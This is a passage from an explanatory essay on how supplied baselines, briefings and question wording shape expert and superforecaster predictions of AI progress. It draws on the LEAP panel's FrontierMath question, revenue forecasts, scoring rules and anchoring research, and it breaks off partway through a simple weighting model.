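# How question design and supplied baselines shape AI capability forecasts

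## What forecasters are told when they are asked about AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are numerical predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, how many people will use them and what effects they will have. Most come from surveys and tournaments, where participants answer a written question with a probability, a date or a quantity. The organisers usually supply more than the question, such as the current value of the quantity being forecast, a chart of its past values, a definition or a link to the data. Forecasting researchers disagree about the effect of this material. It may correct forecasters who would otherwise start from a wrong figure, or it may keep their answers too close to the figure supplied. The wording of the question may also matter more than either effect.

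A 2025 question from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has most of the features that matter. LEAP is an expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and runs it about once a month. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reprints the text that respondents saw.

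### A question about FrontierMath

The first question in the first survey was about FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark (a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI systems). Respondents forecast the highest percentage of its problems that any AI model would have solved by January 1 of 2026, 2028 and 2031.

Below the question, respondents read that FrontierMath has hundreds of original, unpublished problems and that expert mathematicians typically need hours or days to solve one. They also read that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics. A link led to a page where Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, describes its work with more than 60 mathematicians and quotes Fields Medal winners on how difficult the problems are.

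Respondents then saw the best result in Epoch AI's tests as of April 16, 2025, which was 19%, from OpenAI's o4-mini. The survey platform showed past scores on a chart, and respondents could answer by dragging points on that same chart or by typing into boxes.

Further down, respondents found a breakdown of the problems by difficulty. A quarter are in Tier 1, near the level of a mathematics olympiad or a top undergraduate course. Half are in Tier 2, which needs serious graduate training, and the last quarter are in Tier 3, which needs a specialist. In March 2025 an earlier OpenAI model, o3-mini, had solved 15.6% of the Tier 1 problems, 6.8% of Tier 2 and 5.8% of Tier 3, or about 9% overall when weighted by tier size. A careful reader could therefore start from two scores, 9% in March and 19% in April, and draw a very steep line between them.

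LEAP asked forecasters for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for each date. These are quantile forecasts, meaning values that the forecaster thinks the outcome will fall below with a stated probability. Someone who enters 22%, 30% and 38% for the first date thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the best score will be below 22%, an even chance that it will be below 30%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 38%.

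The last part of the page said that LEAP would take the true answer from Epoch AI's reported scores. If Epoch AI published none in the year before a given date, perhaps because models had passed 90% and were no longer being tested, the institute would settle on a figure with at least three outside experts. Only Tiers 1 to 3 would count, although Epoch AI was adding a harder Tier 4 at the time. If the problems changed, the institute would try to commission a run on the April 2025 version. If there was evidence that training data contained the test problems, it could adjust or discard a model's score. That rule matters because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI discloses this, but respondents would not have learned it from the question.

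The 19% on this page is the baseline, the latest known value of the quantity, as shown to the forecaster. The series on the chart is the trend. The rules about Epoch AI, Tier 4 and contaminated models are the resolution criteria, which are used to determine the true answer. The briefing is everything the survey gives forecasters beyond the question itself.

A briefing can also contain a reference class, which is a set of past cases treated as comparable to the one being forecast, and a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred among those cases. For example, a base rate could be the share of older benchmarks on which the top score rose from about 20% to above 70% within three years. LEAP supplied neither for FrontierMath, and some respondents brought their own. One pointed to MATH, an older benchmark on which, by that respondent's figures, the top score rose from 7% in 2021 to 72%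 in 2023 and 90% in 2024. The same respondent thought a jump "from 19% to the 70-80% plus range" plausible by 2028, taking the 19% from the survey and the expected change from elsewhere.

It is hard to say how many respondents looked for their own figures. The median expert spent 44 minutes of active time on each survey of five or six questions, or roughly eight minutes a question, including the written explanation. The timer paused whenever they left the page, so the true time may be longer. Still, many presumably took the figures in the briefing as given.

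### Where the error comes from

A forecast of a quantity has two parts, even when the forecaster never separates them: a belief about where the quantity stands now and an expectation of how far it will move. The outcome also has two parts, where the quantity really stood and how far it really moved. Subtract the outcome from the forecast and the error splits in two:

forecast error = (believed current value − true current value) + (forecast change − actual change)

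This is arithmetic, so it holds for every forecast of this kind. A correct baseline can bring the first bracket to zero, but the second still depends on the forecaster.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the AI Digest, a website, had 421 people forecast AI developments for 2025. One question concerned the combined annualized revenue (the current pace of sales, scaled up to a year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Respondents saw a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of 2024, the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

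If the median forecaster took the $4.7 billion baseline at face value, the stale baseline accounts for only $1.7 billion (6.4 − 4.7) of the $14.4 billion underestimate. The other $12.7 billion (24.0 − 11.3) comes from underestimating growth.

But that calculation assumes people added dollars to the baseline, and Epoch AI found many of them reasoning in multiples, at "2-3× per year", which also multiplies any error in the baseline. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline on the page. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $21.8 billion, which would have closed $5.8 billion of the gap. The stale baseline therefore accounts for 12% of the miss if people added and 40% if they multiplied, and only 33 respondents left an explanation. Epoch AI guesses that a fresh figure would have raised forecasts to $19.2 billion at the high end. Either way, most of the miss came from revenue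 growing about 4.8-fold in a year, which few people expected.

Some of LEAP's baselines were also uncertain or wrong. For a question on the share of US work hours that involve generative AI, respondents saw a baseline of 2%. A later version of the underlying study put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. No official figure existed for the share of ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, so the institute estimated 0.27% by dividing about 36,000 Waymo rides a day by an estimated 13.6 million total rides. A table of blue-collar jobs gave the 2024 total as 4,530,000, which is the white-collar total, although its rows add up to about 4,178,000. The growth rate printed underneath, 2.67%, was right, but anyone who checked it against the printed totals would have got 11%. Baselines are often estimates themselves, and a survey that supplies a bad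 one introduces the same error into every respondent's initial range.

For some quantities, the baseline also limits the change that forecasters can predict. The best score so far on FrontierMath cannot fall, so Murphy and colleagues raised any forecast below the 19% baseline to 19%. Employment and public opinion can rise or fall, so their baselines set no minimum.

A baseline may also change the gain a forecaster expects, and for poor reasons. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster who has not looked at FrontierMath lately thinks the top score is 10%, expects a gain of 25 points by the end of the year, and answers 35%. If the true current score is 19% and the outcome is 40%, the actual gain is 21 points. The forecast is then 5 points too low, because the assumed starting score was 9 points too low and the expected gain was 4 points too high.

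If the same person sees the 19% baseline and still expects a gain of 25 points, they answer 44% and miss by 4, a slight improvement. If seeing 19% makes them cautious and they answer 30%, the first bracket is zero, the second is −10, and the miss is twice what it was without the baseline. Psychologists call this pull toward a number seen beforehand anchoring. One larger mistake has replaced two that offset each other, even though the information they saw was correct.

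### Scoring a forecast

To say that one set of forecasts beat another, somebody has to pick a scoring rule. LEAP has one for each kind of answer.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts for events that either happen or do not. It goes back to Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), a paper on weather forecasts. In its usual modern form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The AI Digest survey included questions on whether OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings of its models during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would go up and a 30% chance for the rating that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both went up, so the first forecast scores (0.6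 − 1)² = 0.16 and the second (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes an event has a 30% chance and reports 30%, their expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting either 10% or 50% would worsen it to 0.25. Murphy and colleagues note that prizes can undermine this incentive, because a large reward for the top few forecasters gives people a reason to report more extreme probabilities than they believe, since winning takes a lucky extreme answer rather than a merely sensible one.

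For quantities, LEAP uses the quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss. *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (2024), a paper on electricity prices, gives the formula. Let q be the probability attached to the quantile, so 0.5 for the median. If the outcome is above the forecast, the loss is q times the distance between them, and if it is below, (1 − q) times the distance. A median forecast of 30% with an outcome of 40% therefore has a loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The real figures were similar. LEAP's median expert forecast 31% for the end of 2025, and the AI Digest survey settled on a best score of 40.7%.

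Away from the median the loss is lopsided. A miss of ten points costs:

| Forecast for | Ten points too low | Ten points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 50th percentile (median) | 5 | 5 |
| 75th percentile | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The penalties are lopsided to make people report the quantile LEAP requested. A 75th percentile should lie above the outcome three times out of four, so each point too low is penalized three times as heavily as each point too high. If the outcome were 40%, the forecaster who entered 22%, 30% and 38% would receive penalties of 4.5, 5 and 1.5, or 11 in all. A no-change forecast, which assumes the quantity stays at its latest value, would put all three quantiles at 19% and receive a total penalty of 31.5.

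### Influence and accuracy

In a split-sample test, survey organisers divide respondents at random and show the baseline to only one half. Suppose the median forecast is 32% with the baseline and 45% without it. The baseline has influenced the answers, but whether it has improved them depends on the outcome, which is not yet known. Here the loss is half the distance, in percentage points, between the median and the outcome. If the outcome is 40%, the baseline made the median worse, with a loss of 4 instead of 2.5. If the outcome is 30%, it made the median much better, with a loss of 1 instead of 7.5.

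LEAP also asked how much AI would affect society by the end of 2040, on a "technological Richter scale" that runs from a leading brand of windshield wipers up to the rise of humans. Respondents knew that LEAP would never resolve this question, because the answer is a matter of judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports what happened when the panel was asked again in the eighth survey. Among experts who answered both times, the share whose likeliest level was "technology of the century", in the class of electricity and cars, grew from 38% to 53%. The newer forecasts may be more accurate, but there will be no outcome to score them against.

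To tell whether a briefing improved accuracy, researchers need both a known outcome and a group that answered the same question without the briefing. LEAP showed the 19% baseline to every respondent, so the score at the end of 2025 can measure how well people forecast with that baseline, but not how well they would have done without it. Beating the no-change forecast proves only that they knew something beyond the baseline.

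Tests of whether supplied information improves forecasts also need many questions. In a year of fast progress, anything shown to forecasters that raises their answers will look like an improvement on a single question, whether or not it would help in a slower year.

### What the disagreement is about

Some argue that surveys should supply the current baseline and trend, because forecasters who have to guess them will often guess wrong and spoil an otherwise good forecast. Critics reply that forecasters stay too close to a supplied number, so their forecasts of a fast-rising quantity come out too low. Others think a question's wording and format affect the answers more than any fact supplied with it.

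This last view rests on framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by wording or format when the quantity asked about is the same. A question about a benchmark involves a value, a date and a probability. LEAP fixed the date and the probability and asked for the value. It could instead have asked how likely it was that a model would solve half the problems by January 1, 2028 (a fixed-year question), or by which year the chance of solving half would reach 50% (a fixed-probability question). A consistent forecaster's answers to all three would fit together. If real forecasters' answers do not, a survey's results depend partly on which form it used. Wording can also be ambiguous. LEAP's third survey included a question on the use of AI in school classrooms, which Murphy and colleagues dropped from their analysis because respondents had read it in opposite ways.

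## The case for supplying the current value and the trend

The case for a full briefing starts from the first bracket of the error formula, the gap between what a forecaster believes about the present and the truth. When organisers ask for the top score on a benchmark in two years but leave out the current score, forecasters have to supply that too. Those who don't follow the benchmark have to guess, so their forecasts combine their view about AI with how recently they read about the benchmark, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

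An outdated starting figure causes much larger errors when the quantity is growing fast. If a forecaster's information is six months old and the quantity grows by 3% a year, their starting figure is about 1.5% too low. But the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, or about 2.2-fold every six months at a steady rate. A forecaster who started from a six-month-old revenue figure would end up below half the true value, even if they predicted the growth rate perfectly.

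Supplying the trend helps forecasters estimate the expected change. Someone who knows only that the best FrontierMath score is 19% has to recall or guess how fast it has been rising. A chart of earlier scores shows them a rate they can accept or dispute.

### A forecast about a virology test

The main example is a survey on AI and biological weapons, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Respondents also estimated how that risk would change if large language models reached various levels of skill, and when models would reach them. TIME dates the survey to between December 2024 and February 2025.

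One of these levels was outperforming the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting virology experiments. The median respondent expected a model to do this after 2030. In April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match a group of top virologists.

The experts got this wrong despite knowing the subject well. They included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology labs and researchers from biosecurity think tanks. About 78% had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, meaning hands-on laboratory work. But the date depends on the AI models as well as the virology, and a molecular biologist has no particular reason to know what the latest model scored. The superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy across many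 subjects, also expected a wait of about five years.

The missing fact also affects the forecast that policymakers would care about most. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models matched the top team. An expert who gave both answers must think models are unlikely to reach that level soon. If a model already has, that expert's own estimate of the risk becomes five times higher.

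It is unclear whether people would revise their forecasts like that. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey that the institute ran in the second half of 2025, after SecureBio's result was public. The 77 respondents' median risk for a similar event in 2028 was again 0.3%. This is not a clean test, because they were different people, the event was slightly broader, and some of them may not have heard of the result. Still, it would be rash to assume that people take a fact about the present into account in every forecast that depends on it.

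The virology example is also less straightforward than it looks, because when the experts answered, the organisers had no comparison of models with top virologists to put in a briefing. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the abstract of the full study, the research team made that comparison only after seeing how much risk the experts attached to the result. TIME reports that the forecasters did not know Seth Donoughe of SecureBio was testing AI systems on this skill. Somebody would have had to measure the baseline first, which is more work than copying a number from a website.

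OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, after the survey had closed. TIME treats the bar as one that models had already cleared, but according to the institute's own summary, they cleared it in the months after the survey. If so, respondents may have had a fair idea of where models stood in January but a very poor idea of how far they would get by April. A current score would have shown them how close the leading model was to the bar, but not how quickly the remaining gap would close.

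Nobody was given a current score when answering the virology question, so the survey cannot show how much one would have helped. The revenue question suggests some caution, since correcting its outdated baseline would have closed between 12% and 40% of the gap. The virology forecasts do show that well-qualified people can miss by five years or more when they rely on their own estimate of current capabilities.

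### Eight minutes a question

LEAP's organisers have a more practical reason for supplying baselines. Murphy and colleagues write that forecasting is slow and tiring, and that long surveys put people off. To counter this, they supply baselines and background information for every question, provide interactive charts that already contain the past data, and pay participants.

Experts spent about eight minutes on each question. In that time they had to read the question and its rules, enter up to nine numbers (three quantiles for each of three dates) and write an explanation. Their explanations averaged 92 words, which takes more than two minutes to type at 40 words a minute. That leaves little time to find Epoch AI's results page, work out which tiers of the benchmark count and check the date of the latest test.

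Having every expert look up the same figure also wastes time. If each of LEAP's 339 experts spent five minutes on it, the total would be about 28 hours, whereas one staff member could do the job more carefully in an afternoon. The experts would not all find the same figure, either. For FrontierMath, they would have started from 9% if they found the March 2025 result and from 19% if they found the April one.

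Forecasters who deliberated longer tended to be more accurate in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Barbara Mellers and colleagues, 2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 geopolitical events over two years. In LEAP, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey and the median member of the public spent 29.

This is a correlation, though, and careful people may both take longer and forecast better for other reasons. A briefing also doesn't ensure that respondents spend the time it saves on thinking. LEAP pays experts a flat $166.67 per survey, so those who no longer have to look anything up can finish sooner, although the accuracy prizes give them some reason not to. Because LEAP introduced the baselines, charts and payments together and gave them to everybody, we can't tell from its data how the baselines affected effort.

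The worry about putting people off is reasonable. The number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23% from the first to the second and by another 4% for the third. Murphy and colleagues do not say why people left, but the survey already takes 44 minutes, compared with a target of 10 to 15 for the Pew Research Center's main opinion panel. That leaves little room to ask respondents to do their own research.

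Supplying facts that respondents would otherwise have to look up saves them time, which is a good reason to do it. The time saved is a weaker reason to expect more accurate forecasts, because if the organisers' figure is stale or wrong, respondents may not search for a better one.

### Disagreement among people with the same facts

Surveys like LEAP exist partly to show how much experts disagree, and a briefing should make the disagreement easier to interpret. The hypothetical forecaster from earlier thinks the top FrontierMath score is 10%, expects a gain of 25 points and answers 35%. Someone who knows the score is 19% and expects a gain of 16 points also answers 35%. They give the same answer even though they disagree about both the current score and the pace of progress. If both start from 19% and keep their expected gains, they answer 44% and 35%, and the 9-point gap comes entirely from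 how much progress they expect.

LEAP, for example, asked experts to forecast the share of US work hours that involve generative AI and showed all of them a baseline of 2%. Murphy and colleagues pooled the forecasts into one distribution and separated the variance due to each expert's own uncertainty from the variance due to differences between experts. The pooled distribution had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 points for 2030. Differences between experts accounted for 35% of the variance for 2025 and 47% for 2030. Disagreement alone therefore produced a standard deviation of about 3.4 points for 2025 and about 15 points for 2030.

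If experts disagree about the future, their forecasts should spread out from a common starting point. But a disagreement of 3.4 points is large for a date only months away, when the supplied baseline was 2%. Some experts probably did not believe the baseline, and they would have had reason to doubt it, since the researchers who produced it later revised it. Supplying a number does not guarantee that everyone starts from it, so some of the remaining disagreement may be about the present.

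After showing respondents the baseline, survey organisers could ask them what they think the current value is. Respondents who reject the official figure could then say so, and the organisers could separate doubts about the data from views about AI.

### Training people to start from base rates

The best experimental evidence that forecasters benefit from this kind of information comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers and volunteer forecasters. Starting in 2011, it was one of five university-based groups that competed to give the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored the tournament.

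*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probabilistic reasoning or no training, and to work alone or in teams. The training warned people about common biases and encouraged them to start with a reference class, looking at how often similar events had happened and then considering the details of the case. It also taught rules of thumb, such as averaging when several estimates are available.

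Training improved both calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means that a forecaster gives clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. The gain in resolution matters because it shows that the trained volunteers did more than give cautious answers, which can be enough for good calibration. If 30% of the events in a tournament happen, someone who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

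Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training across four years of tournaments. It took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with the control group. For example, a forecaster who gives 60% to an event that then happens scores 0.16. An improvement of 6% to 11% would lower that score to between 0.150 and 0.142, about the same as forecasting 61% or 62%. The gain on any one question is small, but it is worthwhile for less than an hour of training if it holds up over hundreds of questions, as it did here.

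Supporters of briefings can fairly cite this as evidence that attention to past cases improves forecasts, but it does not show that giving people a number has the same effect.

The trained volunteers had to find and choose comparable past cases themselves. Searching for a base rate may make people think harder about what drives the outcome, and someone who is given "19%" skips that search. The training also warned the volunteers about their own biases, so they may have treated numbers more sceptically than respondents who get no such warning.

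The training also had several parts, and Chang and colleagues leave the question of which parts helped to future work, so we can't credit the gain to reference classes in particular.

The Good Judgment training covered base rates, but LEAP's 19% for FrontierMath is only a baseline. If the Good Judgment results support adding anything to LEAP's briefing, it is the past record of similar benchmarks, which LEAP left out. They also support training the panel. An hour of training would take each expert a little longer than one extra monthly survey.

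Finally, the tournament's task differed from LEAP's. Its volunteers, who were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, gave probabilities for political and economic events and updated them from day to day. LEAP's respondents mostly answer once, in a few minutes, about quantities that may double within a year.

### Shared facts and shared errors

The most serious objection to supplying a baseline is that if the figure is wrong, everyone who starts from it makes the same mistake, and averaging can't remove it. LEAP reports the median of its experts' forecasts in the hope that individual mistakes will cancel out. But as Murphy and colleagues note, the usual explanation for the wisdom of crowds assumes that people's judgements are independent and unbiased.

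The arithmetic shows when this matters. Suppose that, without a briefing, people's guesses about the current value are off by b on average and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of s. Suppose that, with a briefing, they all adopt a baseline that is off by d. The typical (root-mean-square) error about the present is then:

- for one respondent without a baseline, √(b² + s²);
- for the average of n independent respondents without a baseline, √(b² + s²/n);
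- for either one, with the baseline, d.

Averaging over a large panel removes the scatter s but not the common bias b. A mediocre baseline can therefore make nearly every forecaster more accurate and still make the panel's average less accurate.

For the share of work hours, respondents saw 2%, but the midpoint of the newer range is 4.1%. If that midpoint is right, the value they saw was 2.1 points too low, so d is 2.1 points. The scatter and bias of unbriefed guesses are unknown, so the figures below use made-up values for both, including a scatter of 5 points, and assume a panel of 100.

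| What respondents have | Typical error, one respondent | Typical error, average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline, average guess 1 point off | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| No baseline, average guess 3 points off | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| The 2% baseline | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Supplying the baseline more than halves the typical respondent's error, whether unbriefed people would have been off by 3 points on average or by 1. It makes the panel's forecast more accurate in the first case but less accurate in the second. So the objection is strong only when unbriefed people's errors scatter in both directions instead of leaning in one.

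When AI capabilities are changing fast, errors about their current level often lean in one direction. People with out-of-date information tend to remember lower scores, because scores used to be lower. In the biological-risk survey, respondents had no shared measurement of how models compared with top virologists, and most of them were wrong in the same direction. The median was therefore wrong too, even though they guessed independently. Where an up-to-date and reliable figure exists, leaving it out to preserve independence would usually do more harm than good.

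Supporters also reply that experts given the same facts still reach different conclusions. Across all the LEAP questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, differences between experts made up 51% of the variation in forecasts, even though they all had the same briefing. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%. Such a wide spread suggests that they were not simply copying a supplied number.

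This reply only partly succeeds. LEAP had no unbriefed group, so the disagreement might have been even wider without the shared baselines. Errors can also be correlated when forecasts differ a lot. If experts apply very different growth factors to a baseline that is half the true value, their forecasts will vary widely, but each will be half what it would have been with the correct baseline.

The Good Judgment teams offer better support. Their members shared information and discussed the reasons for their forecasts, and Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found that working in teams improved accuracy. What they learned from each other more than made up for any independence they lost. But teammates bring different facts to a discussion and can challenge each other's mistakes. A briefing gives everyone the same fact, and respondents who answer alone have no one to point out that it is six months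 old.

Whether a survey shares facts or other people's forecasts also matters. After Parry and colleagues showed their respondents the results of a laboratory trial and one another's initial predictions, the respondents' forecasts of biological risk converged into a much narrower range. Because they saw both at once, nobody can tell how much of the convergence came from the trial results and how much from one another's predictions. Researchers who want independent judgements can share the facts and hold back the forecasts until everyone has answered.

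Organisers can find shared errors more easily than scattered ones. After the researchers replaced the work-hours figure with a range, Murphy and colleagues could use its midpoint to estimate how far off their baseline had been for every respondent. They flagged the question, but they could not know what each expert would have answered with a better number, because that depends on whether the expert was adding to the baseline or multiplying it. If the 339 experts had each started from a private guess, there would have been no shared error to flag.

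This argument assumes that the baseline changes only what people believe about the present. If it also makes them expect less change than they otherwise would, their estimates of future change will share an error that neither a larger panel nor a more recent figure will remove.

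## The case against: a supplied number pulls forecasts toward itself

Critics of supplied baselines can accept that a correct figure makes people's beliefs about the present more accurate. They worry that it also makes people expect too little change. This worry comes from fifty years of experiments on anchoring, many of which used numbers far less relevant than a benchmark score.

### A wheel of fortune

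*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic experiment. Participants estimated percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African countries. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true value was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

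A rough measure of the pull is the gap between the answers divided by the gap between the anchors. Here that is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36, so the estimates differed by more than a third as much as the two meaningless numbers did.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number, adjust it toward something more plausible, and stop too early. They found the same pattern when people produced the starting number themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written in ascending order. Multiplying the first few numbers gives a much larger result in the descending version, and the median estimate was 2,250 for that group and 512 for the other. The correct answer is 40,320.

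Psychologists call the main rival explanation selective accessibility. Someone deciding whether the African share is above or below 65% has to think of reasons it might be around 65%, and those reasons are still fresh when they give their own estimate. On this account, a FrontierMath respondent who reads "19%" thinks about why models fail about four out of five problems, and can then easily imagine them continuing to fail.

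Extra time and effort should help if people stop adjusting too early. If the number instead brings to mind facts that fit it, people need a reason to consider the opposite case. Psychologists have not settled why anchoring happens. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor, as the first explanation requires. It also cites a 2021 preprint by Štěpán Bahník arguing that, contrary to the second explanation, anchors do not bring matching examples to mind.

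### How large the pull is

The effect is much better established than its explanations. In the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues tried to reproduce 13 well-known psychological effects (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). They tested anchoring on about 5,000 people with four estimation questions. Instead of first asking whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, they gave participants a true statement. On one question, some read that more than 100 babies are born in the United States each day, and others that fewer than 50,000 are. The first group's mean estimate was 3,200 and the second group's was 26,700. The real number is around 10,000.

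For a survey that supplies baselines, this version is more worrying than the wheel. Both statements were true, and people had no reason to distrust either, yet the averages differed by a factor of eight. Checking every number in a briefing therefore does not rule out the problem.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, pools 2,601 effect sizes from earlier studies. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, and it stayed large after the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts the average answer in the high-anchor group above roughly 80% of answers in the low-anchor group. But about 94% of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular survey.

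The same meta-analysis found weak or no effects from incidental numbers, which people see but never compare with the quantity they are estimating. Most of the numbers on LEAP's FrontierMath page, such as the 60 mathematicians and the 1% chance of guessing an answer, are probably harmless. The 19% is different because it is a past value of the quantity respondents had to forecast. They could even answer by dragging points on the chart that showed the earlier scores, which closely resembles adjusting from a starting value.

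*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. The early studies had found strong and consistent anchoring, but later ones found weaker and less consistent effects.

Expertise does not remove the pull, at least in law. Palo Alto University summarises a meta-analysis of about 30 years of experiments on numerical legal decisions, such as damages and prison terms, by juries and by judges, who set such numbers professionally. Legal decision-makers anchored on prominent numbers in a case, including ones that may have been arbitrary, although the strength of the effect seemed to depend on the situation. Judges are an imperfect comparison for AI forecasters, because forecasters can learn from their errors when questions resolve, while judges never find out what the correct sentence was.

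### The odds of human extinction

The evidence closest to AI forecasting comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with superforecasters and experts. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

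The institute then asked the same sample a different version of the question. Respondents first saw ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then chose the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each risk, according to the institute's report.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X, beside the ten examples | First answer divided by second |
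|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Few surveys, if any, show a larger shift, but the test does not isolate the effect of anchoring. The second version changed the answer format and added a list of mostly rare events, and respondents were seeing the subject for a second time. To separate the effects of the format and the list, the institute would have to show one randomly assigned group the list written in percentages and another the "1 in X" blank without a list. The percentage format may also influence answers. Most percentages that people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write "1%" to express that.

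A follow-up gives better evidence that the list itself affected people's answers. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes asking members of the public again after cutting the rarest events from the list. Several respondents chose the lowest number left. The format had stayed the same, so the shorter list must have changed their answers.

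Karger was unsure whether these people were badly calibrated or only meant that the risk is very low, and chose whichever number on the page seemed to express that. He gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a journalist she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. If people use numbers this loosely, the answers in both versions may reflect the scale on the page more than anyone's view of extinction.

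As of that interview, the Forecasting Research Institute had not run the test on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting personally on the institute's announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That seems right, but even a much smaller effect would still be large. If experts were a thousand times less sensitive than the public, their answers would still fall by a factor of 600, which would turn their median of 3% for extinction from AI into 0.005%.

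The extinction result applies less well to benchmark forecasts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* cites the extinction test in arguing that LEAP's question about three scenarios was biased. One of LEAP's authors replied that the extinction result is a problem with measuring very low probabilities. Few people have a feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, so a list of examples can move their answers almost anywhere. Percentages between 20 and 80 are familiar, and most AI specialists have some idea of how fast benchmark scores rise. A supplied number should therefore affect a FrontierMath forecast far less, though the extinction test doesn't show how much less.

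A supplied comparison can also improve an answer. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more common and changed her answer to one in 70,000. The actual figure is around one in 50,000, so her estimate went from at least 20 times too low to 1.4 times too low. This is one person's guess, and Karger said he did not know whether supplying a comparison would help on average. It helped that the lightning figure was within a factor of about six of the right answer, but nobody knows whether lightning is a good comparison for extinction.

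### When staying close to the baseline is sensible

Many researchers would say that none of this applies to a benchmark's current score. Knowing that the current FrontierMath score is 19% helps a lot in predicting next year's, while a number from a wheel is no help in answering a question about African countries. The psychologist Timothy Wilson treats the influence of arbitrary values as a separate type of anchoring, and only that type is clearly a mistake. A forecaster who moves toward a relevant number may be learning from it.

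A simple model shows how far this defence goes. Suppose a forecaster's answer is a mixture of the baseline and the estimate they would have given without seeing it:

forecast = w × baseline + (1 − w) × own estimate

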